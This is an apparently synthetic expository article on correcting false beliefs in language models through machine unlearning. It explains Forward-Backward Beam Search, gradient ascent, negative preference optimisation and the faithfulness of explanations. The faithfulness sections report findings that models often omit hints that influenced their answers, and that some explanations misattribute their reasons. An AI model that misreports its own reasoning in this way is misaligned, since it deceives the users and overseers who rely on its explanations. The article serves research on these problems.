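# Using machine unlearning to suppress false beliefs and strengthen true ones in a language model

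## What it means for a language model to hold and lose a belief

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from a large body of text. Some of what it learns is wrong, and some of its errors don't appear in any text. To correct an error, a developer can put the right information in the prompt, retrain the model from scratch, or adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the false statement less probable and the true one more probable. The tools for adjusting weights in this way come mostly from machine unlearning, a field that began with requests to delete personal data from trained models. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, applied these tools to the false statements behind wrong answers, and reported that three models of about seven billion weights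 then answered more questions correctly. To judge such a claim, we need some idea of what it means for a model to hold a belief and what would count as losing one.

### Probability, loss and a single update

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It answers questions the same way, and keeps no list of sentences marked true or false. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of asking a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A good model should make "Charles" the most probable next token, and then "Darwin" once "Charles" has been added to the text.

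Multiplying the probability of each token, given the tokens before it, gives the probability of a whole text. These products get very small, so researchers add logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of a text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ is

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss $L$ is the same number with its sign reversed: a text that the model finds improbable has a high loss.

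Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.5 after "Swallows", and "fish" a probability of 0.1 after "Swallows are". The continuation "are fish" then has probability 0.05 and a loss of about 3.0. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Ordinary training, called gradient descent, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. If one such step raises "fish" to 0.12 and leaves "are" unchanged, the loss falls to about 2.8. Gradient ascent changes the minus to a plus, so each step is meant to raise the loss. If a step from the original weights lowers "fish" to 0.08 and leaves "are" unchanged, the loss rises to about 3.2.

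The probabilities after "Swallows are" must still sum to one, so the 0.02 that "fish" lost has moved to other words, perhaps "birds" or "mammals". Nothing in the update rule directs it to the true word. Gradient ascent also doesn't reverse the training that gave "fish" its probability of 0.1. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that the result of training a large network depends on the path that training took, and that raising the loss on one text does not retrace that path.

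A model can assign a high probability to a sentence without holding the belief that the sentence expresses. For example, a model that answers every question about swallows correctly might still be quite likely to continue "Small children sometimes think that" with "swallows are fish".

### Explicit and implicit beliefs

Niwa and colleagues define a belief as a proposition that the model considers true, regardless of whether it is. Knowledge has to be correct and belief does not. A false belief, which they call a "spurious belief", is a belief that is factually wrong. In their notation the model's "belief space" is

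$$\mathcal{B} = \{\, b \in \mathcal{S} \mid \Gamma(b) = \mathrm{True} \,\},$$

with $\mathcal{S}$ the set of all propositions that natural language can express and $\Gamma$ a function that returns True when the model considers $b$ true. All the difficulty sits in $\Gamma$, and the formula leaves it unspecified. This settles what kind of thing a belief is supposed to be without supplying a test for one.

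They then divide beliefs by origin. An explicit belief is a proposition that the model has taken unchanged from its training data. An implicit belief is one that the model has formed by combining several pieces of information or by analogy. Their example of an implicit belief starts with two harmless inputs, "fish have gills" and "swallows fly as if swimming". A model that combines them badly could conclude that swallows are fish and have gills, and so answer "yes" when asked whether swallows have gills. They offer this as an illustration and did not observe it in a model.

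They do offer evidence that implicit beliefs are common. They had their models generate the beliefs behind given answers and measured how much of that text matched the pretraining corpus word for word. The overlap was 20 to 32 percent, depending on the model and the dataset. For comparison, GPT-4 and Claude 3 paraphrases of sentences from the training data overlapped by roughly 55 to 80 percent. This large gap makes simple copying unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the models had formed these propositions during training, because a model asked for a reason can also invent one on the spot, and the invented text would also have low overlap.

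If implicit false beliefs are as common as this suggests, correcting a model's false beliefs will often be difficult. A developer could in principle find and delete the source of an explicit false belief, but the swallow belief has no such source. It comes from a true statement about fish and a fair description of how swallows fly, and deleting those would remove good information from the model.

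### Whether a model has beliefs at all

The main doubt is that a system that continues text has no beliefs to correct. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, because the model basically generates statistically likely continuations. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explained that his concern was the use and misuse of words, and that readers who thought he was making a metaphysical claim had misread him.

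*Are language models rational?* (2024) accepts that a model's internal states represent the world and asks whether any of them are beliefs. On this view, representing something is not enough, because a wish does that too. A belief is distinguished by the standard of correctness that governs it. Next-word training gives reason to question whether a model's states are governed by that standard, since a model lowers its loss by matching its training text, including the mistakes.

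The force of these objections depends on one's theory of belief. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it, along with rationality and suitable desires, predicts its behavior well enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that theories of this kind allow a range of artificial systems to have beliefs. It also cites the estimate that most philosophers of mind are probably representationalists, who hold that a belief requires the right kind of internal representation. On their view, predicting a system's behavior well would not settle whether it has beliefs.

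The interpretationist's condition can be tested. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case they collected 16 responses, including a numerical probability, a plain decision, and bets at stated odds. They then fitted a single number between 0 and 1 to each case, read it as the model's degree of belief, and checked whether the number inferred from some responses predicted the others. For the most capable models, it ranked held-out responses correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions often changed when the same problem was posed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder concede that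 a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

Their finding gives limited support to the work on false beliefs. Niwa and colleagues used older, small models, closer to the weak end of that range, where attributing beliefs to a model was least predictive. The tasks also differ, since one involves a guess about a single patient and the other a lasting belief about swallows.

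Even if models clearly had beliefs, measuring them would remain a problem. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it at least plausible that models have degrees of confidence. But they warn that the experimental techniques for measuring that confidence may not track the truth, in which case the reported values would generally be wrong.

Most researchers who try to change a model's beliefs set these questions aside and judge whether it holds a belief by how it behaves across many tests. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) defends this practice partly by arguing that stricter definitions would also rule out many beliefs that people hold. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) gives a usable criterion. A system appears to believe a proposition if it answers consistently across different phrasings of the question and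 also gets the implications right. For example, a system that believes eagles are birds should say that eagles lay eggs.

The swallow example is a real error from their paper. Their model answered "yes" when they asked whether a swallow has gills, but "no" when they put the sentence "Swallows are not fish" before the question. One wrong answer cannot show whether the model believed that swallows are fish, and an answer that a four-word reminder overturns does not look like a firm conviction. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) later extended the criterion in *Believe It or Not*, where they also ask whether a belief survives challenge and whether the model represents it internally as it represents genuine knowledge.

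### Three aims that share the word "unlearning"

Cao and Yang coined "unlearning" in 2015 to describe systems that could forget chosen data and whatever they had derived from it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that most early work responded to privacy rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand that their data be erased. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) applied gradient ascent to the task, maximizing the loss on the text to be forgotten, and others extended the methods to copyrighted books and dangerous knowledge. The term now broadly means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows the influence of chosen data, or so that it no longer asserts a chosen piece of knowledge.

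The training text comes in up to three sets. The forget set holds texts that training should make less probable. The reinforce set holds texts that state the true belief, which training should make more probable. The retain set holds other texts, used to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. In privacy deletion, the forget set is part of the original training data and the retain set is the rest of that data. Niwa and colleagues train on a forget set and a reinforce set, and their objective has no term for a retain set.

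Undoing the effect of particular training data is the oldest aim and has the most exact definition of success. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set. The standard of comparison is a model that someone trains from scratch on $D$ without $F$, and unlearning succeeds if its result is statistically indistinguishable from that model. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For every set $R$ of possible models,

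$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\text{unlearned} \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ make the standard strict.

By this standard, a model that stops answering can still have failed to unlearn correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a forget set of two circles and a star, drawn from data with many other circles and few other stars. A model retrained without these three shapes still gets the two circles right, because it learned about circles from the remaining data, and fails only on the star. An unlearned model that failed on the circles would have forgotten too much. A model can also refuse to answer questions about the data while still being influenced by it. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes a model trained, without permission, on another model's worked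 solutions to mathematical problems. It could refuse every question in that dataset and keep the general skill it gained from the solutions.

Removing a piece of knowledge is a wider aim, because the forget set is only a sample of what must be removed. Triantafillou and colleagues' standard is a model trained without any example of the knowledge, including examples the developer never found. For the swallow belief, those examples include every rewording of "swallows are fish", so a model that no longer produces the sentences in the forget set may still hold the belief. Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which supposedly forgotten content came back after a paraphrased question, a question in another language, a little more training, or storing the weights at lower precision. They also ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still assert that the Eiffel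 Tower is in the capital of France. The training data doesn't determine this, so someone has to decide how much the model should forget.

Replacing a false proposition with a true one is a form of model editing, which changes a trained model so that it gives a specified new answer in place of an old one. An edit succeeds if the model also gives the new answer when the question is reworded, and its answers about unrelated facts stay the same. In a standard test case, researchers edit a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and it must then say so however the prompt describes the tower. Removing the false answer is not enough, because a model that has stopped calling swallows fish may call them mammals or decline to answer. Even if the model gives the right new answer, the old association may still influence it. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues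 (2026) therefore accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that the evaluation includes tests for this remaining influence.

Two of these 2026 papers set out to clean up the vocabulary, and they hand the contested word to opposite sides.

| Aim | Name in Triantafillou and colleagues | Name in Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the effect of chosen training data | untraining | machine unlearning |
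| Remove a piece of knowledge | unlearning | suppression, obfuscation or refusal, depending on the method |
| Replace one proposition with another | model editing | knowledge editing |

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that training fits a finite set of examples while learning generalizes beyond them, so "unlearning" should refer to removal that also generalizes. Yoon and colleagues argue that only deletion of a specified dataset has an objective standard of comparison, and that using the same word for other goals lets authors promise deletion but show only that the model doesn't produce the information. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors stated what each qualified version of it guarantees.

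Both schemes leave a gap that matters more for false beliefs than the choice of word. Each defines unlearning by comparison with a model trained without certain documents, but an implicit false belief may have no documents to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest in a footnote that their definition could extend to forget sets from outside the training data. Xu and colleagues allow requests that name no training data if the request specifies its target and what to compare the result with.

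The method of Niwa and colleagues spans several of these categories. They kept only training questions whose text and answer both occur in the pretraining corpus, reasoning that a model can only unlearn what it was trained on. But the model generated the sentences they suppress, and most of that wording is not in the corpus. Their stated ideal is a model that retains every belief except the false ones, and nobody can train such a model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues would classify the gradient ascent as suppression, and the training on true beliefs is closer to editing. The experiments of Niwa and colleagues can therefore be judged only by the standard for editing, which is whether the model now gives the right answer to the questions it trained on and to others that depend on the same fact.

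## Finding the false belief behind a wrong answer

A developer has to identify a false belief before suppressing it. One question in OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, is which animal has the best camouflage in the Sahara: a koala bear, a horned viper, a gyrfalcon or a sloth. OLMo, one of the three models that Niwa and colleagues studied, chose the gyrfalcon, an Arctic falcon. Several errors could produce that answer. The model might believe that gyrfalcons live in deserts, that their feathers are the colour of sand, or that horned vipers are easy to see. It might also have no relevant belief and have picked an option whose wording happened to score well.

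In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) examined why their system, which combined a language model with a logic solver, had answered 50 questions wrongly. Incorrect beliefs caused about 30 percent of the errors. In roughly another 30 percent, the system had missed a rule it needed. For example, it concluded that a person cannot survive the loss of a lung because it overlooked that people have two. Bad inference rules, ambiguous statements and questions with more than one valid answer each accounted for about 10 percent. These proportions may not apply to a language model that answers without a solver, but a developer who assumes that a false belief is behind every wrong answer will probably often suppress the wrong thing.

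### Asking the model what it believes

The simplest method is to ask the model whether specific statements are true. Kassner and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes". To find statements to ask about, they turn each answer option into a sentence and have the model generate premises that would imply it, then premises for those premises. They also ask the model whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the conclusion. The resulting network, which they call a belief graph, averages more than 350 nodes per question.

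A graph like this can expose a false belief. One question asked which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, and the system wrongly accepted river deltas. That answer followed from the model's confident beliefs that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir can always provide fresh water.

The graphs also expose contradictions. The model accepted that heating ice melts it and that melting ice leaves a puddle, but denied that heating ice leaves a puddle. At least one of these judgments had to be wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. Kassner and colleagues used a solver to change the judgments the model was least confident in until few contradictions remained. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points on three datasets, while accuracy moved by one point or less. This method handles confident errors poorly. In the river delta case, the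 model had correctly rejected the final answer, and the solver overturned that judgment to fit the two false beliefs.

Niwa and colleagues object that asking the model what it believes doesn't identify the beliefs it used in its answer. A model may answer "yes" to hundreds of statements about falcons and deserts, but few of them, if any, will have affected its choice of the gyrfalcon.

### Tracing the answer to training data

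Training-data attribution starts from the answer and looks for the training texts that did most to produce it. Many of these methods derive from influence functions, which estimate how the loss on an answer would change if training had given one text slightly more weight. For a training text $d$ and a question with its answer $q$, the score is

$$\tau(d,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(d),$$

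where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The simplest version, Grad-Dot, leaves out $H$ and takes the dot product of the two gradients. A text scores highly if a training step that makes it more probable would also make the answer more probable.

Niwa and colleagues compared their method with attribution. Searching the whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much computation, so they searched only the supporting evidence that comes with each dataset. For the gyrfalcon question, attribution returned a sentence about how little food a desert contains, which does not explain the error. The evidence consists of correct facts, so no method could have found a false belief in it, but they present the result as a weakness of attribution.

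A search of the full training data might do better, though recent tests give mixed results. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion weights on invented facts, so that they knew which documents contained each fact. The attribution method TRAK recovered about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10 percent when it appeared in 50 differently worded ones. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent. Plain keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

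The usual training loss caused part of the trouble. Its gradient for a token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the token, so a token predicted with probability 0.99 contributes almost nothing to the score, even if it is the one that contains the fact. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with one that lacks this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With both changes, Grad-Dot recovered 100 percent of the documents in one difficult setting, up from 1 percent.

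Results also vary with the test. In *DATE-LM* (2025), attribution beat keyword search at tracing facts, though earlier comparisons had found the opposite. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained a system to rank documents by how well they support a model's answer. It raised average recall within the top ten results from 37 to 52 percent, which still misses almost half of the supporting documents.

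All of these experiments concern facts stated in a document. For an implicit false belief, like the one about swallows, attribution could at best find the harmless sentences that led to it, and a developer would still have to guess how the model had combined them.

### Forward-Backward Beam Search

Niwa and colleagues have the model write out the belief by filling in a blank. Their prompt contains the question, the words "The concise fact to solve the problem is that", the blank, and then "Therefore, the answer is" followed by an answer. The text that fills the blank is a candidate false belief if that answer is the model's own wrong one, and a candidate true belief if it is the correct one.

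A language model normally writes from left to right, so it would fill the blank without regard to the answer that follows. Their Forward-Backward Beam Search (FBBS) takes both sides into account. Let $x$ be everything before the blank, $y$ everything after it, and $b$ the text in the blank. FBBS looks for the $b$ that maximizes

$$P(b, y \mid x) = P(b \mid x)\; P(y \mid x, b).$$

The first factor, the forward part, is the probability of the sentence given the question. The backward part is the probability of the answer once the sentence is in place. Nobody can try every possible sentence, so FBBS builds one token at a time:

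1. The model ranks possible next tokens, given the question and the sentence so far, and FBBS takes the top eight. The log-probability of each token is its forward score.
2. For each of the eight, the model finishes the sentence by repeatedly adding the most probable next token. FBBS then computes the log-probability of $y$ after the finished sentence, which is the token's backward score.
3. FBBS combines the two scores into a weighted sum.
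4. The four tokens with the highest sums stay in the search, and the process starts again for the next position.

With $w$ for the weight, the sum in the third step is

$$S = w \log P_{\text{fwd}} + (1-w)\log P_{\text{back}}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(\alpha\left(\frac{2t}{\hat T}-1\right)\right)},$$

where $t$ is the position of the token and $\hat T$ is the length of the finished sentence from step 2. The idea is to favour fluent text early in the sentence and to steer towards the answer later. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the emphasis shifts. Niwa and colleagues tried 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and chose 0.3.

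At that setting, $w$ falls from $1/(1+e^{-0.3}) \approx 0.57$ at the start of the sentence to $1/(1+e^{0.3}) \approx 0.43$ at the end, so the two scores count almost equally throughout. Even at 0.7, the weight would fall only from 0.67 to 0.33.

An example with invented numbers shows how the search chooses a token. Suppose the search has produced "The gyrfalcon is commonly found in the" and is comparing "Arctic" and "Middle" as the eighth token. Both lead to finished sentences of 20 tokens, so $w = 1/(1+e^{-0.06}) \approx 0.515$ for both.

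| Candidate | $P_{\text{fwd}}$ | $P_{\text{back}}$ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arctic" | 0.40 | 0.05 | $0.515 \times (-0.92) + 0.485 \times (-3.00) \approx -1.92$ |
| "Middle" | 0.10 | 0.60 | $0.515 \times (-2.30) + 0.485 \times (-0.51) \approx -1.43$ |

By default, the model would most likely write "Arctic", which is true. But "Middle" gets a higher score, because a sentence that continues with "Middle East" can make "gyrfalcon" a likely answer to a question about the Sahara, while a sentence about the Arctic makes that answer unlikely.

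As its formulas are written, FBBS is an approximation, because the forward score covers only the current token while the objective multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the sentence. It is also slow, since a 20-token belief requires 160 finished sentences even if the search follows only one partial sentence at a time.

### What the search found

For the gyrfalcon question, FBBS returned a sentence that places the bird in the Middle East and describes it as blending into the sandy ground of the Sahara. This would explain the wrong answer much better than the sentence about scarce food. But it is a single example that Niwa and colleagues picked, and they don't report checking whether OLMo would affirm the sentence if asked.

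Only 20 to 32 percent of the wording of such beliefs occurs in the pretraining data, so a developer who searched the corpus for a belief would usually find no source. Paraphrased training sentences overlap more with the corpus, which Niwa and colleagues take as a sign that the models constructed the beliefs themselves. But paraphrases tend to keep names and stock phrases from the original sentences, which are in the corpus. A better comparison would use newly written false sentences on the same subjects. If those also overlapped by about 25 percent, the beliefs' low overlap would not be evidence of where they came from.

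They also compared FBBS with three other ways of generating beliefs. In post-hoc explanation, a model receives the question and the answer and generates the information that connects them. Forward-only search omits the backward score, and backward-only search omits the forward score. For each method, they trained models on the resulting text and measured accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from several Wikipedia articles. FBBS gave the highest overall accuracy on both the training questions and new ones. Post-hoc explanation sometimes corrected more of a model's wrong answers, but it also caused the model to get other questions wrong.

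Forward-only search is a weak baseline here because it never uses the answer, so it should produce the same sentence for the wrong answer as for the right one. The comparison with post-hoc explanation is more informative and suggests that FBBS produces better training text. It doesn't show whether FBBS finds the cause of an error, since a sentence can be useful for training even if it didn't influence the original answer.

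### Whether the stated belief caused the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. FBBS beliefs may not be faithful, because the models first answered each question directly, without writing any belief, and FBBS then searched for a sentence that would make the given answer probable. Such a search will return some sentence whatever the real cause was. In the invented example, the model gave "Arctic" four times the probability of "Middle", and the search still chose "Middle". The model may therefore not hold the belief that FBBS returns.

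Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied a close relative of this problem: models that write out reasoning towards an answer they can already see. One of their measures of rationalization is the share of the model's initial surprise at the answer that the reasoning removes,

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(A \mid Q,R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)},$$

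where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $A$, given question $Q$ and, in the first term, reasoning $R$. They limit the value to between 0 and 1. If the average is −4 without the reasoning and −1 with it, the measure is 0.75. Sound reasoning also makes its conclusion more probable, so only an unusually high value is a warning sign. The backward score in FBBS depends on the same quantity, the probability of the answer given the text, and the search pushes it up.

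When Peng and colleagues told a model to keep the answer out of its reasoning, fewer words from the answer appeared, but the model's choice of each next word depended more on the answer. FBBS has a better safeguard. It uses the answer only to decide which candidates to keep, and every candidate must be among the eight tokens that the model ranks highest without seeing the answer. This rules out wildly implausible tokens, but the true and false tokens in the gyrfalcon example would both pass.

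*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can misreport its reasons: omitting something that influenced the answer, and naming something that did not, which is a false attribution. Much of the recent evidence against models' explanations concerns omission. Researchers put a hint in the prompt, see the answer change, and check whether the model mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models acknowledged the hint in 87.5 percent of their reasoning before answering, but in only 28.6 percent of the answers that users would see. These rates also depend on how the explanations are judged. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic classifier rated 69.7 percent of explanations faithful and another 82.6 percent.

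Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. This distinction matters for correcting beliefs, because a developer who finds one of three real causes can still make progress, while a developer given a false cause will suppress a sentence that had nothing to do with the error.

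Evidence on false attribution is more encouraging, at least for capable models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answer to a slightly different question. Across 18 models, the explanations reduced prediction errors by 11 to 37 percent. They also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some access to its own reasons. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations misled all five predicting models. The rate was about 15 percent for the smallest model and 6 to 8 percent for most of the large ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that larger models explained their own decisions better. The favourable results may therefore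 not apply to the small models that Niwa and colleagues used.

A more direct test uses unlearning itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) had a model explain its answer, trained it to make one sentence of the explanation less probable, and then asked the question again without letting it write any reasoning. They repeated this for every sentence. If the answer changed while answers to other questions stayed the same, the unlearned sentence had probably influenced the original answer. On OpenBookQA, unlearning at least one sentence by itself changed the answer in 44 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the model. The four models had between three and eight billion parameters, so this is the closest available evidence on the kind of model that Niwa and colleagues used.

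The remaining cases are hard to interpret. The training may have failed to remove the information, the model may have had another way to reach the same answer, or the explanation may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a lower bound. The figure may still be too high for finding false beliefs, because some of the sentences they removed simply stated the answer, and removing such a sentence can change the answer without revealing a belief behind it.

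They also asked people to rate how well each sentence supported the answer, and the ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with how much the sentence had influenced the model. Niwa and colleagues did no human evaluation, but they propose one as future work to assess whether the beliefs they found seem reasonable. The weak correlation suggests that such an evaluation would reveal little about whether the models had used those beliefs.

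*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) discusses a proposal that researchers should attribute a belief to a model only if its behaviour meets conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Under this proposal, a single verbal report, such as an FBBS sentence, is not enough. A developer could further test whether OLMo holds the belief by asking it in several phrasings where gyrfalcons live, asking other questions whose answers depend on the same claim, and then suppressing only that sentence to see whether the camouflage answer changes.

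### Establishing that the statement is false

Niwa and colleagues label a belief by the answer it leads to. A sentence that leads to a wrong answer goes into the forget set, and one that leads to the right answer goes into the reinforce set. Nobody checks whether the sentence is true, so a true sentence can end up in the forget set and a false one in the reinforce set. For example, "Horned vipers are the only animals in the Sahara" would lead a model to the right answer, and training would then make this false claim more probable.

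True statements can also lead to answers that count as wrong. On the question about reservoirs, the model Kassner and colleagues used rejected the official answer, mountain glaciers, because glaciers will not always be there. For a question about what could fill a beach ball, the answer key listed oxygen but not water, though either would work. An error in the answer key is especially damaging because it puts a true statement in the forget set and a false one in the reinforce set.

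A developer should therefore check each sentence separately from the answer. The first step is to split the sentence into single claims. The gyrfalcon sentence makes two claims, one about where the bird lives and one about its camouflage. In other sentences, only one of the claims might be false. Each claim also needs enough context to be clearly true or false. For example, "Glaciers provide fresh water" could mean that they do so now or that they always will.

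The claim then needs to be checked against outside evidence, because the model's own beliefs are in doubt. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, recommend comparing claims with external knowledge bases and with fact-checking organizations that know the region or subject. They warn against treating the amount of text on one side as evidence. Posts that question medical science tend to do better on social media than posts that support it, and a few hostile websites may supply most of the text on an obscure subject. For such subjects, they advise looking for several authoritative sources.

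Some claims will be neither plainly true nor plainly false. "The United Kingdom is a member of the European Union" was true until the end of January 2020. Suppressing that sentence could also weaken the model's correct knowledge that the country was a member for decades before then, so it is better to train on a dated claim, such as "The United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020". If informed people still disagree about a claim, it should be neither suppressed nor strengthened. A developer can instead reinforce an accurate description of the disagreement. Ferentinos and colleagues urge particular caution with political subjects, where a correction can easily become an intervention in a legitimate debate.

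Even a small error rate in these labels can put hundreds of statements in the wrong set. OLMo answered 93.1 percent of about 70,000 HotpotQA training questions correctly, which leaves about 4,830 wrong answers. If each wrong answer yields one sentence for the forget set and 5 percent of those sentences are true, training will suppress about 240 true statements. A reinforce set with the same size and error rate would strengthen about 240 false statements.

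The result is much worse if a developer looks for false beliefs behind correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that every wrong answer comes from a false belief and every correct answer from a true one, and that a checker mislabels 5 percent of each kind of belief. The checker then flags about 4,590 false beliefs, but also about 3,260 of the 65,170 true ones.

| Procedure | False statements in forget set | True statements in forget set | Share that is true |
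|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers only, 5 percent of labels wrong | 4,590 | 240 | 5% |
| All answers, one check | 4,590 | 3,260 | 42% |
| All answers, two independent checks that must agree | 4,360 | 160 | 4% |

With one check, more than two fifths of the statements in the forget set would be true, because true statements are much more common to begin with. Requiring a second check to agree removes most of these true statements and loses only about 230 of the false ones. The second check helps less when both checks make the same mistakes, as two fact-checkers often will if they rely on the same encyclopedia article.

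## Training methods that make a false belief less probable

Once a developer has a checked forget set that includes, for example, the sentence "Swallows are fish", the next step is to change the weights so that the model becomes less likely to produce that sentence. The simplest method is gradient ascent. Its main defect is that it has no natural stopping point, and several later methods were designed to fix this.

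### Why gradient ascent does not stop by itself

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a forget set of prompts $x$ and continuations $y$. Gradient ascent minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

which is the same as raising the usual loss. Ordinary training has a floor, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the loss therefore cannot fall below 0. The logarithm of a probability has no floor. Cutting "fish" from a probability of 0.1 to one in a million raises its loss from 2.3 to 13.8, and a further cut to one in a trillion raises it to 27.6. No reader would notice the second cut, since the model almost never writes the word in either case, but it improves the objective by more than the first.

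The push also gets stronger as training goes on. A model computes a score for each possible token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For a token with probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to its logit is $1-p$, the same factor that gives confidently predicted tokens little weight in training-data attribution. As gradient ascent lowers $p$, this factor grows, from 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ to 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. A confident false belief therefore weakens slowly at first and then quickly, and the push stays near full strength after the belief is gone.

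*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributes catastrophic collapse, a sudden loss of the model's general abilities, to the constant push of gradient ascent. The paper proves that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a steady rate for as long as it runs. A language model uses the same weights for everything it does, so a long enough drift damages abilities far beyond the forget set.

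In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimated this damage step by step. They trained Llama-2-7B for about 60 updates and compared the gradient of the unlearning objective with the gradients of the loss on the forget set and on other text. The estimated harm to other text rose and fell with the effect on the forget set and occurred mostly between steps 20 and 40. The early layers were affected most, and the researchers think these layers hold general knowledge.

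The output of a collapsed model is easy to recognize. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. After gradient ascent on 10 percent of the data, a model with one billion weights answered a question about the jobs of an author's parents by repeating the word "always" over and over. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) offers a possible explanation: an update can make a word less probable by lowering its own logit or by raising the logits of other words, which need not make sense.

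Three standard measures of remaining knowledge did not detect this failure. The repeated "always" scored 0.00 on all three, where lower is better, because it had nothing in common with the original answer. A developer who tracked only the probability of "Swallows are fish" would also have counted the collapse as a success.

The damage from gradient ascent varies. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, found that on TOFU it lowered the average probability of the forgotten answers from 0.99 to 0.17, while a score for general usefulness fell from 0.63 to 0.46. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, it reduced all scores to zero, including those for knowledge it was supposed to leave alone. Wang and colleagues also found that plain gradient ascent can remove more than it damages if it stops early enough, but the right moment is hard to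 predict. When Zhang and colleagues removed 1 percent of TOFU, the result was best at the sixth update and then got much worse, and they found no pattern in the best stopping time across tasks.

Also training the model on text it should produce instead may make gradient ascent more stable. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) combines gradient ascent with training on safe answers, on the hypothesis that these answers partly redirect the updates. The true beliefs in Niwa and colleagues' method could have a similar effect but don't limit the gradient ascent term.

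### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) does put a limit on it. Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They dropped the preferred answer and kept the rejected one. Let

$$r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

be the probability of the forget text divided by its probability in the starting model $\theta_0$. The loss for one text is

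$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. With $\beta = 0.1$ it starts at about 13.9, so that is the most that any amount of suppression can gain.

To find the gradient, differentiate the logarithm and use $\nabla r = r\,\nabla \log r$:

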